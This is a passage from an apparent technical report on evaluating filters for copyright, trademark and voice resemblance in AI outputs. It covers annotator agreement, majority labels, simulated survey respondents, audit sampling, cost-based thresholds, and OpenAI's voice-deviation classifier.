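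The sample is also fairly small. If the 200 pictures were a simple random sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 77% and 88%, and kappa between about 0.54 and 0.75. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a model that can't recognize a character may misclassify all ten pictures of that character.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. The researchers' final version asked whether the model detected "any copyrighted character" and told it to name the one it found. They also tried a version that named the character to look for:

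| Model and characters | Accuracy, "any" character | Kappa | Accuracy, named character | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, original sample | 82.5% | 0.65 | 69% | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-34b, original sample | 78% | 0.56 | 66.5% | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet, original sample | 71% | 0.43 | 65.5% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4V, 50 new characters | 80% | 0.52 | 58.4% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet, 50 new characters | 78% | 0.49 | 49.1% | 0.15 |

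Naming the character may have biased the model's answers, as a leading question does in a survey. Or the two versions of the question may sometimes have different correct answers. The human annotators followed guidelines similar to the general version, so they could answer yes for a picture of a copyrighted character other than Elsa, while a model asked about Elsa could correctly answer no. In either case, an operator who rewords a judge's question has to check its answers against people's again.

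GPT-4V's kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.52 on the new characters, though its accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points. These figures imply that chance agreement rose from 0.50 to about 0.58. If it had stayed at 0.50, kappa would have been 0.60, so more than half of the decline came from a less even mix of answers. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare without knowing how common each answer was.

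### When people disagree with one another

The six annotators didn't always agree with each other either. Pairs of them mostly had kappas between 0.6 and 0.8, and GPT-4V's agreement with individual annotators was slightly lower on average. GPT-4V's score of 0.65 measures agreement with the majority, which is easier to match than a single person, so it doesn't show that the detector was about as good as a person.

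Suppose half the pictures show a character and each person independently gives the right answer 90% of the time. Two people would then agree on 82% of the pictures, with a kappa of 0.64. A perfect detector would agree with any one person on only 90% of the pictures, with a kappa of 0.80, because that person is wrong about the other 10%. But the majority of five such people would be right on 99% of the pictures, and a sixth person would match that majority on about 89%, with a kappa of 0.79. GPT-4V did noticeably worse than this sixth person would, even though the example's kappa of 0.64 between two people is near the bottom of the range for pairs of annotators.

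This calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that mistakes are independent, and a blurry or half-finished character can mislead everybody. It also assumes that each picture has a right answer. That is reasonable for "Is this Mario?", but people can give different honest answers when asked who made a shoe. If 20% of shoppers would name the sportswear company, a classifier asked whether the shoe looks like that company's does best to answer no, which matches the other 80%. No classifier can agree with individual shoppers more often than that on this picture.

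Similarity ratings have a comparable ceiling. If an operator averages the ratings of *k* people for each picture, the highest correlation that a perfect metric could expect with those averages is

√[*kB* / (*kB* + *W*)]

With *B* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.0, the ceiling is 0.77 for one rater and 0.95 for six. On a question that divides people more, with *B* = 0.25 and *W* = 1.0, it is 0.45 for one rater and 0.77 for six. If six people rated each picture, a metric with a correlation of 0.75 would be close to the ceiling on the second question but well below it on the first. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the metric's correlation and not how well people agreed.

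### Whose judgment the labels record

Annotators can agree closely with one another and still judge pictures differently from ordinary viewers. The authors who labeled the character pictures had also compiled the list of characters, so they presumably knew what Cuphead, the hero of a 2017 video game, looks like. Many people who saw a picture of him in an advertisement would not recognize him. The authors' labels are good evidence of whether a picture contains the character, but they probably overstate how many ordinary viewers would recognize some of the less famous ones. The authors also knew what they were trying to show, which may have influenced their labels.

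Crowd workers have less of a stake in the result, and an operator can recruit hundreds of them. But some will rush through a dull task, so the operator needs to include a few pictures with obvious answers to catch careless work. Crowd workers also know they are being asked to compare pictures, so they may examine a stripe that a shopper would never notice.

Experts can identify stock elements, but their judgments are a poor guide to what ordinary people would think. Three trademark lawyers might all agree that the striped shoe comes from another company, because they know how such designs circulate, while a fifth of running-shoe buyers are wrong about who made it.

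Only actual consumers of the product can settle whether an output causes source confusion. They are the most expensive group to recruit, and they will often agree with one another less than researchers do. A kappa of 0.4 among consumers may therefore reflect source confusion more accurately than a kappa of 0.8 among researchers. An operator who discards the consumers' labels as unreliable would remove the disagreement that the filter has to predict.

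### The problem with majority labels

Many datasets reduce several people's answers to one label by majority vote. This works well when the minority has made a mistake, such as overlooking Mario in the corner of a picture. It fails for source confusion, because a court may find infringement at a net confusion of 20%, even though the majority label would be "no harm".

Suppose an operator treats a picture as harmful when it confuses at least 15% of viewers, and tests a filter on 1,000 pictures:

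| Pictures | Viewers confused by each | Majority label | Harmful under the operator's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 3% | No | No |
| 40 | 20% | No | Yes |
| 10 | 70% | Yes | Yes |

A classifier that reproduced the majority labels exactly would have an accuracy of 100% and a kappa of 1, but it would miss 40 of the 50 harmful pictures. The usual agreement statistics can't reveal this failure because the majority labels don't mark those 40 pictures as harmful.

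The alternative is to train the classifier on every individual answer. If a share *s* of viewers says yes and the classifier predicts *ŝ*, a standard training penalty called log loss has the average value

−*s* log *ŝ* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *ŝ*)

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −*s*/*ŝ* + (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ŝ*) = 0, and the only solution is *ŝ* = *s*. Training on individual answers therefore pushes the classifier toward the true share, even if each picture has only one answer, provided that it can learn from many similar pictures. The same penalty applied to majority labels pushes it toward the probability that a majority of the annotators will say yes:

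| True share confused | Target with individual answers | Target with majorities of 5 people | Target with majorities of 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 83% |

Using more annotators makes the majority labels less useful here, although it normally improves a dataset. With 21 annotators per picture, a shoe that confuses one viewer in five almost always gets the same majority label as a shoe that confuses nobody.

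An operator could try to compensate with a very low threshold, since the probability of a majority "yes" label still rises with the share of viewers a picture confuses. With five annotators, a threshold of 4% would in principle separate pictures that confuse 20% of viewers from those that confuse 5%. But of 1,000 pictures that confuse 20%, only about 58 would get a "yes" label, and with 21 annotators only about one would. The classifier would have few examples to learn from, and labeling mistakes could easily outnumber them.

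A classifier trained on the share of viewers each picture confuses is harder to test than to train, because the measured shares contain sampling error. If 25 people judge a picture that truly confuses 20% of viewers, the share in the sample will typically be off by √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25), or 8 percentage points. With 400 people, it will typically be off by 2 points. A fair test therefore needs either many answers for each picture or a calculation that subtracts the sampling error from the classifier's apparent error. To estimate net confusion, the classifier must also predict the share for the same shoe without its stripes.

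### Listeners, algorithms and courts

In music copyright, researchers have compared how people, programs and courts judge the same disputes. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) used disputes from 1915 to 2018 in seven jurisdictions, with 30 of the cases from the United States. The researchers counted 18 of the 40 cases as infringement and 22 as no infringement.

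The researchers recruited 51 people, 48 of them native Chinese speakers. One group of 28 heard the disputed parts of the original recordings, which lasted 25 seconds on average. The other 23 heard only the melodies, played on a computer piano in the same key and at the same tempo, and read the lyrics separately. After reading instructions adapted from those given to American juries, everyone rated how similar the two songs were from 1 to 5 and said whether the second infringed the first.

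The study also tested two algorithms. Percent melodic identity lines up two melodies and counts the notes that match:

PMI = 100 × matching notes / average length of the two melodies

If the melodies have 20 and 24 notes and 11 notes match, the result is 100 × 11/22 = 50%. The other algorithm, Musly, compares the overall sound of two recordings, such as their instruments and rhythm. The table shows how often each method matched the outcome, with kappas calculated from the published results:

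| Method | Outcomes matched | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no infringement" | 55% | 0 |
| One listener's yes-or-no answers, full recording | 58% on average | About 0.1 |
| Musly | 68% | 0.35 |
| Percent melodic identity | 75% | 0.50 |
| Average similarity rating, full recording | Up to 83% | About 0.65 |

Individual listeners were barely more accurate than someone who always answered that the song did not infringe. The melody group did about as well, at 57.5%, and people who only read the lyrics were right 51.5% of the time, no better than chance. But the average similarity ratings from people who heard the recordings predicted outcomes better than either algorithm. These listeners were reluctant to say that a song infringed, but they still tended to rate infringing pairs as more similar, so the researchers could classify the pairs by choosing a cutoff on the average ratings that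 corrected for this reluctance.

Yuan and colleagues chose the cutoffs using the same 40 cases they used to measure accuracy, which makes all three scores look better than they would on new cases. The difference between 83% and 75% is only three cases. The results are stronger evidence for pooling people's ratings than for preferring people to algorithms.

Some of the mismatches had little to do with how similar the music sounded. George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" shares more than half its melody notes with "He's So Fine" in the disputed passage. A judge found that Harrison had copied it subconsciously, although listeners rated the recordings below 2 out of 5 for similarity. In another case, the drum patterns in a drug advertisement were nearly identical to those on an earlier record, but the advertiser won because the patterns were so common that it could have created them independently.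 In a case against the Bee Gees, the melodies were remarkably alike, but the group showed that it was unlikely to have heard the other song.

Court outcomes also come from an unusual sample of disputes. People rarely pay for a trial when the answer is obvious, so they tend to settle clear cases of copying and drop weak claims. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 17 cases, listeners were almost always right about randomly paired songs but right only about 50% to 60% of the time about songs from real lawsuits. An accuracy of 58% is therefore weak evidence of how people would do on everyday outputs, most of which resemble nothing in particular. Even a perfect measure of similarity would fail to predict some court outcomes, because the cases that reach trial tend to be close.

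Researchers can get much higher agreement by asking a narrower question. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (October 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues looked for copies of training music in the output of their own music generator. They generated 994 single-instrument parts, and four search methods flagged 171 of them as suspiciously close to something in the training data. Some parts had several possible sources, so there were 213 matches to check. Three of the authors listened to each match and assigned it to one of six categories, such as a copied recording, a copied composition, a commonplace similarity or no relation.

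All three listeners chose the same category for 178 matches (84%), two of the three agreed on another 30, and all three differed on the remaining five. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to more than two judges, compares the average agreement between pairs of listeners with chance. When only two listeners agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the average agreement is (178 + 30 × 1/3) / 213 = 0.88. The reported kappa of 0.75 then implies chance agreement of about 0.53. On the simpler question of whether a match was a copy at all, all three listeners agreed 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

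The listeners had a set of written rules for borderline cases and could hear the two parts alone and in context. They were also judging whether music had been reproduced, which is much closer to a question of fact than whether a song takes too much from another. They had written the paper and worked out the rules together, so ordinary listeners might have agreed less.

Raw agreement with their labels can be misleading. The best search method, the team's own musicDNA, flagged 29 of the 32 confirmed copies, along with 30 of the 139 parts that were not copies. It agreed with the listeners on 138 of the 171 parts, or 80.7%, while a program that flagged nothing would have agreed on 81.3%. Kappa distinguishes the two, at 0.52 for musicDNA and 0 for the program that flags nothing. musicDNA's kappa is still well below the listeners' agreement with one another. The pool excludes any copies that all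 four search methods missed, so musicDNA's recall across all 994 parts may be lower than 29 out of 32.

### Could simulated respondents replace a panel?

If real panels are too slow and expensive, an operator might ask a language model to answer as a panel would. The most encouraging evidence comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which about 9,300 Americans had said how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash received a description of each respondent's age, income and other characteristics, were shown the product and answered the same question.

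When the researchers asked the models for a number from 1 to 5, they mostly got a 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. They then let the models answer in their own words. A program compared the embedding of each answer with those of five reference statements, from definitely unwilling to definitely willing to buy, and turned the similarities into a probability for each rating. With this method, GPT-4o reproduced the ranking of the products about 90% as well as one half of the human respondents reproduced the other half's ranking. The researchers call this reaching 90% of human test–retest reliability.

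In one of their side experiments, removing the personal characteristics made Gemini's answers follow the human distribution even more closely, but its success at ranking products fell from 92% of the human level to 50%. Its answers reflected how people usually respond to such surveys and depended little on the product. A simulator of confusion surveys could fail in the same way. It might report that 12% of people name the market leader for every running shoe, a realistic-looking figure that would not help identify which shoes cause more confusion. Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, and others for a company that builds such models.

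Simulating confusion also differs from simulating purchase intent in a way that may matter a lot, because the model has to make a particular mistake as often as people do, rather than express a plausible preference. A model that can identify every Adidas shoe may immediately recognize that a striped shoe is not one of them, and must then estimate how many shoppers couldn't tell.

Newer and stronger models have been tested mainly on opinion polls. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, compared sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, with the results of real surveys. They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

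*r* = *V* / *G*

Here *G* is the model's average squared error, and *V* is the average variance of one person's answer. On older surveys, the models were as accurate as samples of between 6 and 23 respondents. On 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, which the models could not have seen in training, they were as accurate as samples of between 7 and 49.

If a simulator were as accurate as 23 respondents on confusion questions, its estimate of a 20% share would typically be off by √(0.2 × 0.8 / 23), or about 8 percentage points. At 49 respondents, the error would be about 6 points. That could help an operator decide which pictures need a real survey, but it would not reliably distinguish a shoe that confuses 20% of shoppers from one that confuses 12%. The worst tenth of the questions also accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full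 human samples for single high-stakes questions.

Combining several models doesn't help much. All sixteen together were about as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. High agreement between two models is therefore poor evidence that either agrees with people.

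Real answers to related questions helped far more. On a set of weekly polls, the best model's answers were worth those of 31 respondents, which rose to about 50 when its prompt included the real results for half of the survey. An operator could similarly give a model the results of real confusion surveys on several shoes before asking about a new shoe.

A simulator might estimate net confusion better than either of the shares used to calculate it. If it predicts that 34% of people would name the company for the striped shoe and 25% for the plain one, both numbers could be 13 points too high and the difference of 9 points would still be right. Bang and colleagues found that errors cancelled in this way when they estimated the opinions of groups such as younger voters. Adding the model's predicted gap between the group and the whole population to the real overall result raised the estimate's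 worth from 27 to 116 respondents. Errors about the stripes themselves would not cancel, so a model that always detects the stripes would overstate the difference.

There seems to be no published test of simulated respondents on confusion questions. In a related study, Kaiser asked real people and GPT-4o "digital twins" which brands they knew, considered and bought, but people can know a brand well without mistaking another company's shoe for it. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a paper on generating whole sets of survey answers, warns that synthetic responses "may distort minority views" and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions. That warning applies to confusion surveys because confused consumers are usually a minority.

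Lawyers have begun to consider the method for a more limited purpose, planning surveys for litigation. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest using simulated respondents to find unclear questions and decide whether to commission a real survey. They work for a consulting firm that provides expert evidence, and they describe simulated surveys as helping with planning "rather than serving as evidence". They cite no court ruling on whether such surveys are admissible.

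A developer could test this directly and fairly simply by surveying people about 50 new pictures and 50 matching controls, asking a simulator the same questions, and comparing the two estimates of net confusion. The surveys would have to be new, because a model's training data may include published results. For example, a model that gives the correct figure of 29% for the Bad Spaniels dog toy may be repeating an account of the case. In Bang and colleagues' study, one model's answers were as informative as those of 345 respondents on a famous American survey, but no more informative than those of 79 respondents on any of the other six survey programs.

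## False negatives and where to set the threshold

Even a filter that predicts people's judgments well will pass some harmful outputs. Suppose an image service generates a million pictures a day, and 1% of them are harmful under the operator's policy. The filter has a recall of 90% and flags 2% of the harmless pictures:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
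| Harmless | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Each day 1,000 harmful pictures get past the filter and reach users. Of the 28,800 pictures it flags, 9,000 are harmful, so its precision is 31%. The 2% false positive rate is optimistic, since the brand judges in the UNBRANDING test wrongly flagged between 14% and 56% of unbranded pictures.

A lower threshold would catch some of the 1,000, but only those whose scores fell just short. Many misses have scores close to zero.

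### Why filters miss a resemblance

The simplest cause of false negatives is an incomplete reference list. Suppose a new shoemaker becomes known for a zigzag sole, and a generator learns the design from the shoe's launch photographs. A filter that compares pictures with a list of known designs can't match the sole until somebody adds it to the list. Chang and colleagues expect a brand-recognition filter to have the same trouble with a completely new brand.

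A detector can also miss a mark because it is too small. Many embedding networks first shrink a picture to about 224 pixels across. If a street scene is 2,048 pixels wide and a runner's shoe carries a logo 60 pixels wide, the logo shrinks to about 7 pixels, though a person looking at the full-size picture might recognize it easily. The operator could cut the picture into 50 tiles and check each one, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per tile would add up to about 5% per picture.

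An image can resemble a brand's product in shape without containing a logo. When Chang and colleagues sorted generated pictures by hand, some had no complete logo but still suggested a particular brand. A logo detector would not flag a curved glass bottle with a blank label, even if it made most people think of Coca-Cola.

A filter that checks only some of a video's frames may miss a likeness that appears between them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes Pinterest's system for measuring policy violations, which gives its labeling model only selected frames from each video. If the striped shoe turns toward the camera for a third of a second, a filter that checks one frame per second will miss the stripes about two times in three. Checking every frame would fix that, but it wouldn't catch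 a likeness that no single frame contains, such as a cartoon character's way of walking.

Speech has a similar problem. A generated sentence can sound natural alone but clearly wrong next to the same speaker's other lines (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026, *SpeakerSleuth*).

The last cause is a judge model that can't recognize the work. The generator and the judge often have different training data, so the generator could reproduce the little-known photographer's picture of the empty shoe, and a judge without a reference could classify it as an ordinary sports photograph.

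Lowering the threshold enough to catch the zigzag sole, the blank bottle or the empty shoe would also flag a great many harmless pictures, so the operator needs a longer list or a different kind of detector for these cases. People also cause misses by altering pictures to get them past a filter.

### Counting misses that nobody reviews

If reviewers look only at flagged pictures, the operator can measure precision but not recall. In the example, reviewers would find 9,000 harmful pictures among the 28,800 flagged. They would find the same number if 20,000 of the day's pictures were harmful and the filter caught only 45% of them. In that case, 11,000 harmful pictures would have reached users instead of 1,000.

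Complaints don't fill this gap. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the measured share of views going to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Complaints about unrequested resemblance are probably even less informative. A user who doesn't recognize the zigzag sole won't report it, and the shoemaker won't see the picture unless the user publishes it.

The operator can instead pick passed pictures at random and have people judge them. In a sample of 3,000 from the 971,200, they should find about three misses, but by luck they may find none. If a share *q* of the passed pictures is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no harmful picture is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample satisfies

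*n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *n* = 3,000, the upper limit is 0.1%, so a clean audit is compatible with about 970 missed pictures a day here. To rule out more than 100 a day, the operator would need a clean sample of about 29,000.

The limit is not an estimate of the true rate. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial patient had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is.

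If the sample of 3,000 contains three misses, the best estimate is 971 misses a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to 2,840. Recall could be anywhere from 76% to 98%, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

### Auditing the riskier pictures more often

An operator can find more violations with the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious pictures more often, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. In Pinterest's system, an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from existing safety models. A small addition to the score gives even the least suspicious items some chance. The analysts then weight each result by the inverse of its selection chance, so oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the estimate. Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way as when they sampled the same number of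 items by views alone.

For the image service, suppose 50,000 of the passed pictures had scores just below the threshold and contain 800 of the 1,000 misses. The other 921,200 contain 200. The operator reviews 1,500 pictures from each group:

| | Passed pictures | Misses | Expected in a sample of 1,500 | Each one found represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 800 | 24 | 33 |
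| All others | 921,200 | 200 | 0.3 | 614 |

Reviewers should now find about 24 misses instead of three. But the standard error of the estimated total falls only from about 570 to about 390, because a single miss in the second group adds 614 to the estimate. Unlisted marks and obscure works also tend to be in the second group. If the operator put nearly all the reviews into the first group, the estimate could be less certain than one from a plain random sample. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as weighting by the score itself.

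Pinterest also counts views instead of items, so a violation that a million people see matters more than one that nobody opens. Counting views would suit resemblance too, since a striped shoe in a national advertisement does more harm than one in a deleted file, but an image service usually doesn't know where its pictures end up.

### Mistakes in the audit itself

Pinterest uses a multimodal language model to label its samples, which makes daily audits affordable. But if the model labels a share *r* of harmful items correctly and wrongly labels a share *f* of harmless ones as harmful, the measured rate is

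measured rate = *r* *q* + *f*(1 − *q*).

When harm is rare, most of the error in the estimated number of misses comes from *f*, the rate at which the labeler wrongly flags harmless pictures. Suppose a labeler catches 90% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Among the 971,200 passed pictures, it would correctly label 900 of the 1,000 misses, but it would also label about 970 harmless pictures as harmful. The operator would count about 1,870 misses, almost twice the true number.

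Solving the equation for *q* corrects this:

*q* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The correction works only if the operator knows *f* precisely. To check a rate of 0.1%, people would have to review thousands of harmless pictures. A brand judge with a false-alarm rate of 20% would be useless here because it would falsely report about 194,000 misses a day.

Human auditors will miss some of the same copies that the filter misses. A reviewer who has never seen the photographer's picture of an empty shoe will pass the copy, as the judge model did. If reviewers find no misses in a sample, that therefore limits only the rate of misses they can recognize. To test for the others, an operator could commission pictures that deliberately resemble obscure works, mix them into the filter's input, and count how many pass. This would measure the filter's recall on those works, but not how often the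 generator copies them in normal use.

Misses take more work to identify when the harm is source confusion. If the policy treats a picture as harmful when it confuses 15% of shoppers, one reviewer can't determine whether the picture is a miss. Showing each of 3,000 pictures to 25 shoppers would require 75,000 answers, not counting any control group.

### The threshold that minimizes expected cost

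Once an operator can estimate the probability *p* that a picture is harmful, the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *C*_FP be the cost of a false alarm and *C*_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the picture has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, because it is a mistake only if the picture is harmless. Passing it has an expected cost of *pC*_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

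*pC*_FN > (1 − *p*)*C*_FP,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag pictures that are more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1/21 probability of harm, or about 4.8%.

The table compares three settings of the image service's filter. The costs are daily totals, in units of one false alarm.

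| Recall and false-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% and 6% | 300 | 59,400 | 60,900 | 65,400 | 89,400 |
| 90% and 2% | 1,000 | 19,800 | 24,800 | 39,800 | 119,800 |
| 75% and 0.5% | 2,500 | 4,950 | 17,450 | 54,950 | 254,950 |

Each of the three settings results in the least total harm under one of the weightings of missed resemblances against false alarms, so nobody can call a threshold too strict or too lenient without some view of how serious each error is.

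Low precision doesn't prove a threshold is wrong, either. Moving from the third setting to the second flags another 16,350 pictures, of which only 1,500 (9%) are harmful. If missing a harmful picture is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the move is still worthwhile because 9% is above the break-even rate of 4.8%.

The formula requires the actual probability of harm, which a filter's raw score usually isn't. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless pictures gives the striped shoe a 90% probability of harm. In the training mix, a picture with that score is nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. In everyday use, harmless pictures outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the odds of harm become 9 to 99 and the probability is about 8%. An operator who compared uncorrected scores like this one with a threshold of 4.8% would flag far too many pictures.

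Similarity scores from different embedding models have no common scale. Lee and colleagues built dialogues with five lines by one speaker and, in some versions, converted one line into another person's voice. They then used two embedding models to flag dialogues in which a line's average similarity to the others fell below 0.4. With one model, this cutoff caught 88% of the dialogues in which the voice changed gender, but it also flagged 64% of those in which the voice never changed. With the other, it caught 38% and wrongly flagged 8%.

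For source confusion, the operator also has to turn an estimated share of confused shoppers into a probability of harm. Suppose the policy limit *h* is 15%, and the true share follows a bell curve around the filter's estimate, typically differing from it by 6 percentage points. If the estimate for the striped shoe is 12%, there is about a 31% chance that the true share is at least 15%. With a cost ratio of 20, the operator should flag any picture with more than a 4.8% chance of reaching that limit. This puts the threshold *t* on the estimated share at 5%, well below *h*. A more accurate filter would let the operator raise *t* closer to 15%, so small designers whose shoes confuse almost nobody would face fewer false alarms.

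### Who bears the costs

A false alarm usually hurts the user, who loses a picture and perhaps some time. If the filter keeps blocking a common design feature, small designers who need that feature lose more.

When a detector misses a harmful resemblance, the picture can mislead a shopper into buying the wrong shoe and hurt the company or artist whose work it resembles. The user and the operator may also face legal claims, but the operator pays only if somebody finds the picture and traces it back to the service.

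An operator that counts only its own costs will tend to set the threshold too high for works whose owners are unlikely to sue. A film studio can search for copies of its characters and pay for a lawsuit, while a photographer may never learn that her picture was copied. Her loss could still be large compared with her income. A fairer calculation would include losses the operator doesn't bear, though estimates of these will be rough.

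### Regenerating, reviewing or blocking

Blocking is expensive for the user, and a cheaper response to a flag justifies a lower threshold. When the user didn't ask for the resemblance, the service can simply draw another picture. Suppose this costs a tenth as much as a false alarm that blocks the picture, a miss still costs 20, and the replacement has a 0.1% chance of being a miss. Regenerating is then worthwhile when

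*p* > 0.1/20 + 0.001,

or above about 0.6%, instead of the 4.8% that justified blocking.

Generating new pictures until one passes the filter works badly when the prompt keeps producing the same brand. Suppose 17 of every 20 pictures for a prompt contain a logo, and every such logo is harmful. Suppose also that the filter misses 10% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, with the same error rates on each new attempt. The first picture then has an 8.5% chance of being harmful and passing, and a 14.7% chance of being harmless and passing. If the service refuses the request after one flag, 8.5% of users receive a harmful logo. If it keeps generating pictures until one passes, 8.5/(8.5 + 14.7), or 37%, of users receive one. A service should therefore limit the number of attempts and change the prompt or steer the generator between them, as CIDER does.

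The model could also draw several pictures and choose the one with the least resemblance. Models may find comparison easier than a yes-or-no verdict. In the *SpeakerSleuth* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the best match for a speaker from three candidates 81.5% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When asked whether a dialogue was consistent, it had a balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent dialogues equal weight, of only 64.7%, against 50% for guessing. These results are about voices and may not apply to pictures. Even the picture with the least resemblance could still be harmful.

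Human review makes sense for doubtful cases. If a review is a fifth as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer is always right, review is better than either passing or blocking the picture when *p* is between 1% and 80%. Reviewing all 28,800 flags at 30 seconds each would take 240 hours, or 30 people working eight hours every day. A user who asked for a picture of a running shoe would probably rather get a new picture in a few seconds than wait for a review. Review is more suitable when the user needs that particular picture, for instance because they have a license or intend a parody.

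### The voice check in GPT-4o

A voice product can't replace a sentence the user has already heard. During testing of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's own, although the user had not asked for an imitation.

As OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains, the company trained the model to use a few preset voices that it had made with voice actors. It also added a separate classifier that checks the sound while the model is speaking. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. OpenAI reported these results:

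| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

OpenAI wrote that the system caught "100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice" in its internal tests and called the remaining risk minimal. The test material included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and samples of human speech. OpenAI did not explain how far a voice had to drift for the deviation to count as "meaningful". If the testers left out slight drifts toward the user's voice, the 100% figure doesn't cover them, though some listeners might find them unsettling.

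The company also didn't report how many clips it tested to get these figures. If the classifier had caught all of 300 deviations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three.

The precision is just as hard to apply to everyday use. If half of the test clips contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 with perfect recall would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal clips. If the same error rates applied to whole conversations and only one in 1,000 contained a deviation, about 98% of the disconnections would be unnecessary. Both deviation rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI did acknowledge that the system might cut off more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. Accepting unnecessary disconnections is reasonable if hearing one's own voice from a machine is much worse than having to restart a chat.

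Checking voices was easier than filtering shoes because the classifier's reference list contained every voice the model was allowed to use. The classifier could reject any other voice without knowing whose it was, whereas an image service can't list every permitted shoe. But this kind of check misses a copied voice if that voice is on the approved list. It would have passed "Kyle Snow", the alleged copy of Paul Lehrman's voice, because Lovo offered it to customers as a standard option.

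A general audio-language model would probably be a poor substitute for the dedicated classifier. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o's audio model to judge their dialogues, it caught 32.8% of the lines where the voice changed gender and 29.5% of those where it changed to a similar voice. It also wrongly rejected 27% of the consistent dialogues. When it received the other speakers' lines as text, it caught only 6.3% of the gender changes. Longer clips helped the best models in the study, which suggests that any check on live speech involves a tradeoff between deciding early on little evidence and letting the user hear more of the wrong voice.

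### What later voice system cards report

Voices still drift in newer products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists voices that are inconsistent or shift after long pauses as a known limitation of the company's live translation model. Another version, *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, adds that the voices may change gender. A voice can shift or change gender without imitating a real person, and Google published no detection rates for these faults.

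OpenAI's newer documents are also less specific than the 2024 card. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) describes classifiers that can stop a conversation over harmful content, but gives no results for voice matching. The *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers the models that succeeded Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI tested impersonation without system-level safeguards and says the models' behavior on voice cloning and impersonation complied with its policies by default. The card reports no precision or recall for a voice check. Its other safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so their results don't show how often failures happen in normal use.

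Besides ending the call, the system can now steer the model toward a safer answer, interrupt it or play a spoken safety message. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) says that ChatGPT uses predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating a real person. Since July 31, supported audio has also carried a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. The watermark can help someone investigate a suspicious recording later, but it doesn't reduce the voice's resemblance to a real person.

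In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) announced a wider selection of approved voices for developers, and custom voices on request. A classifier that only compares the output with the approved voice would miss a custom voice that sounds like someone who hasn't agreed to its use, so OpenAI would have to check for this before approving the voice.

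## Deliberate evasion and the robustness of similarity scores

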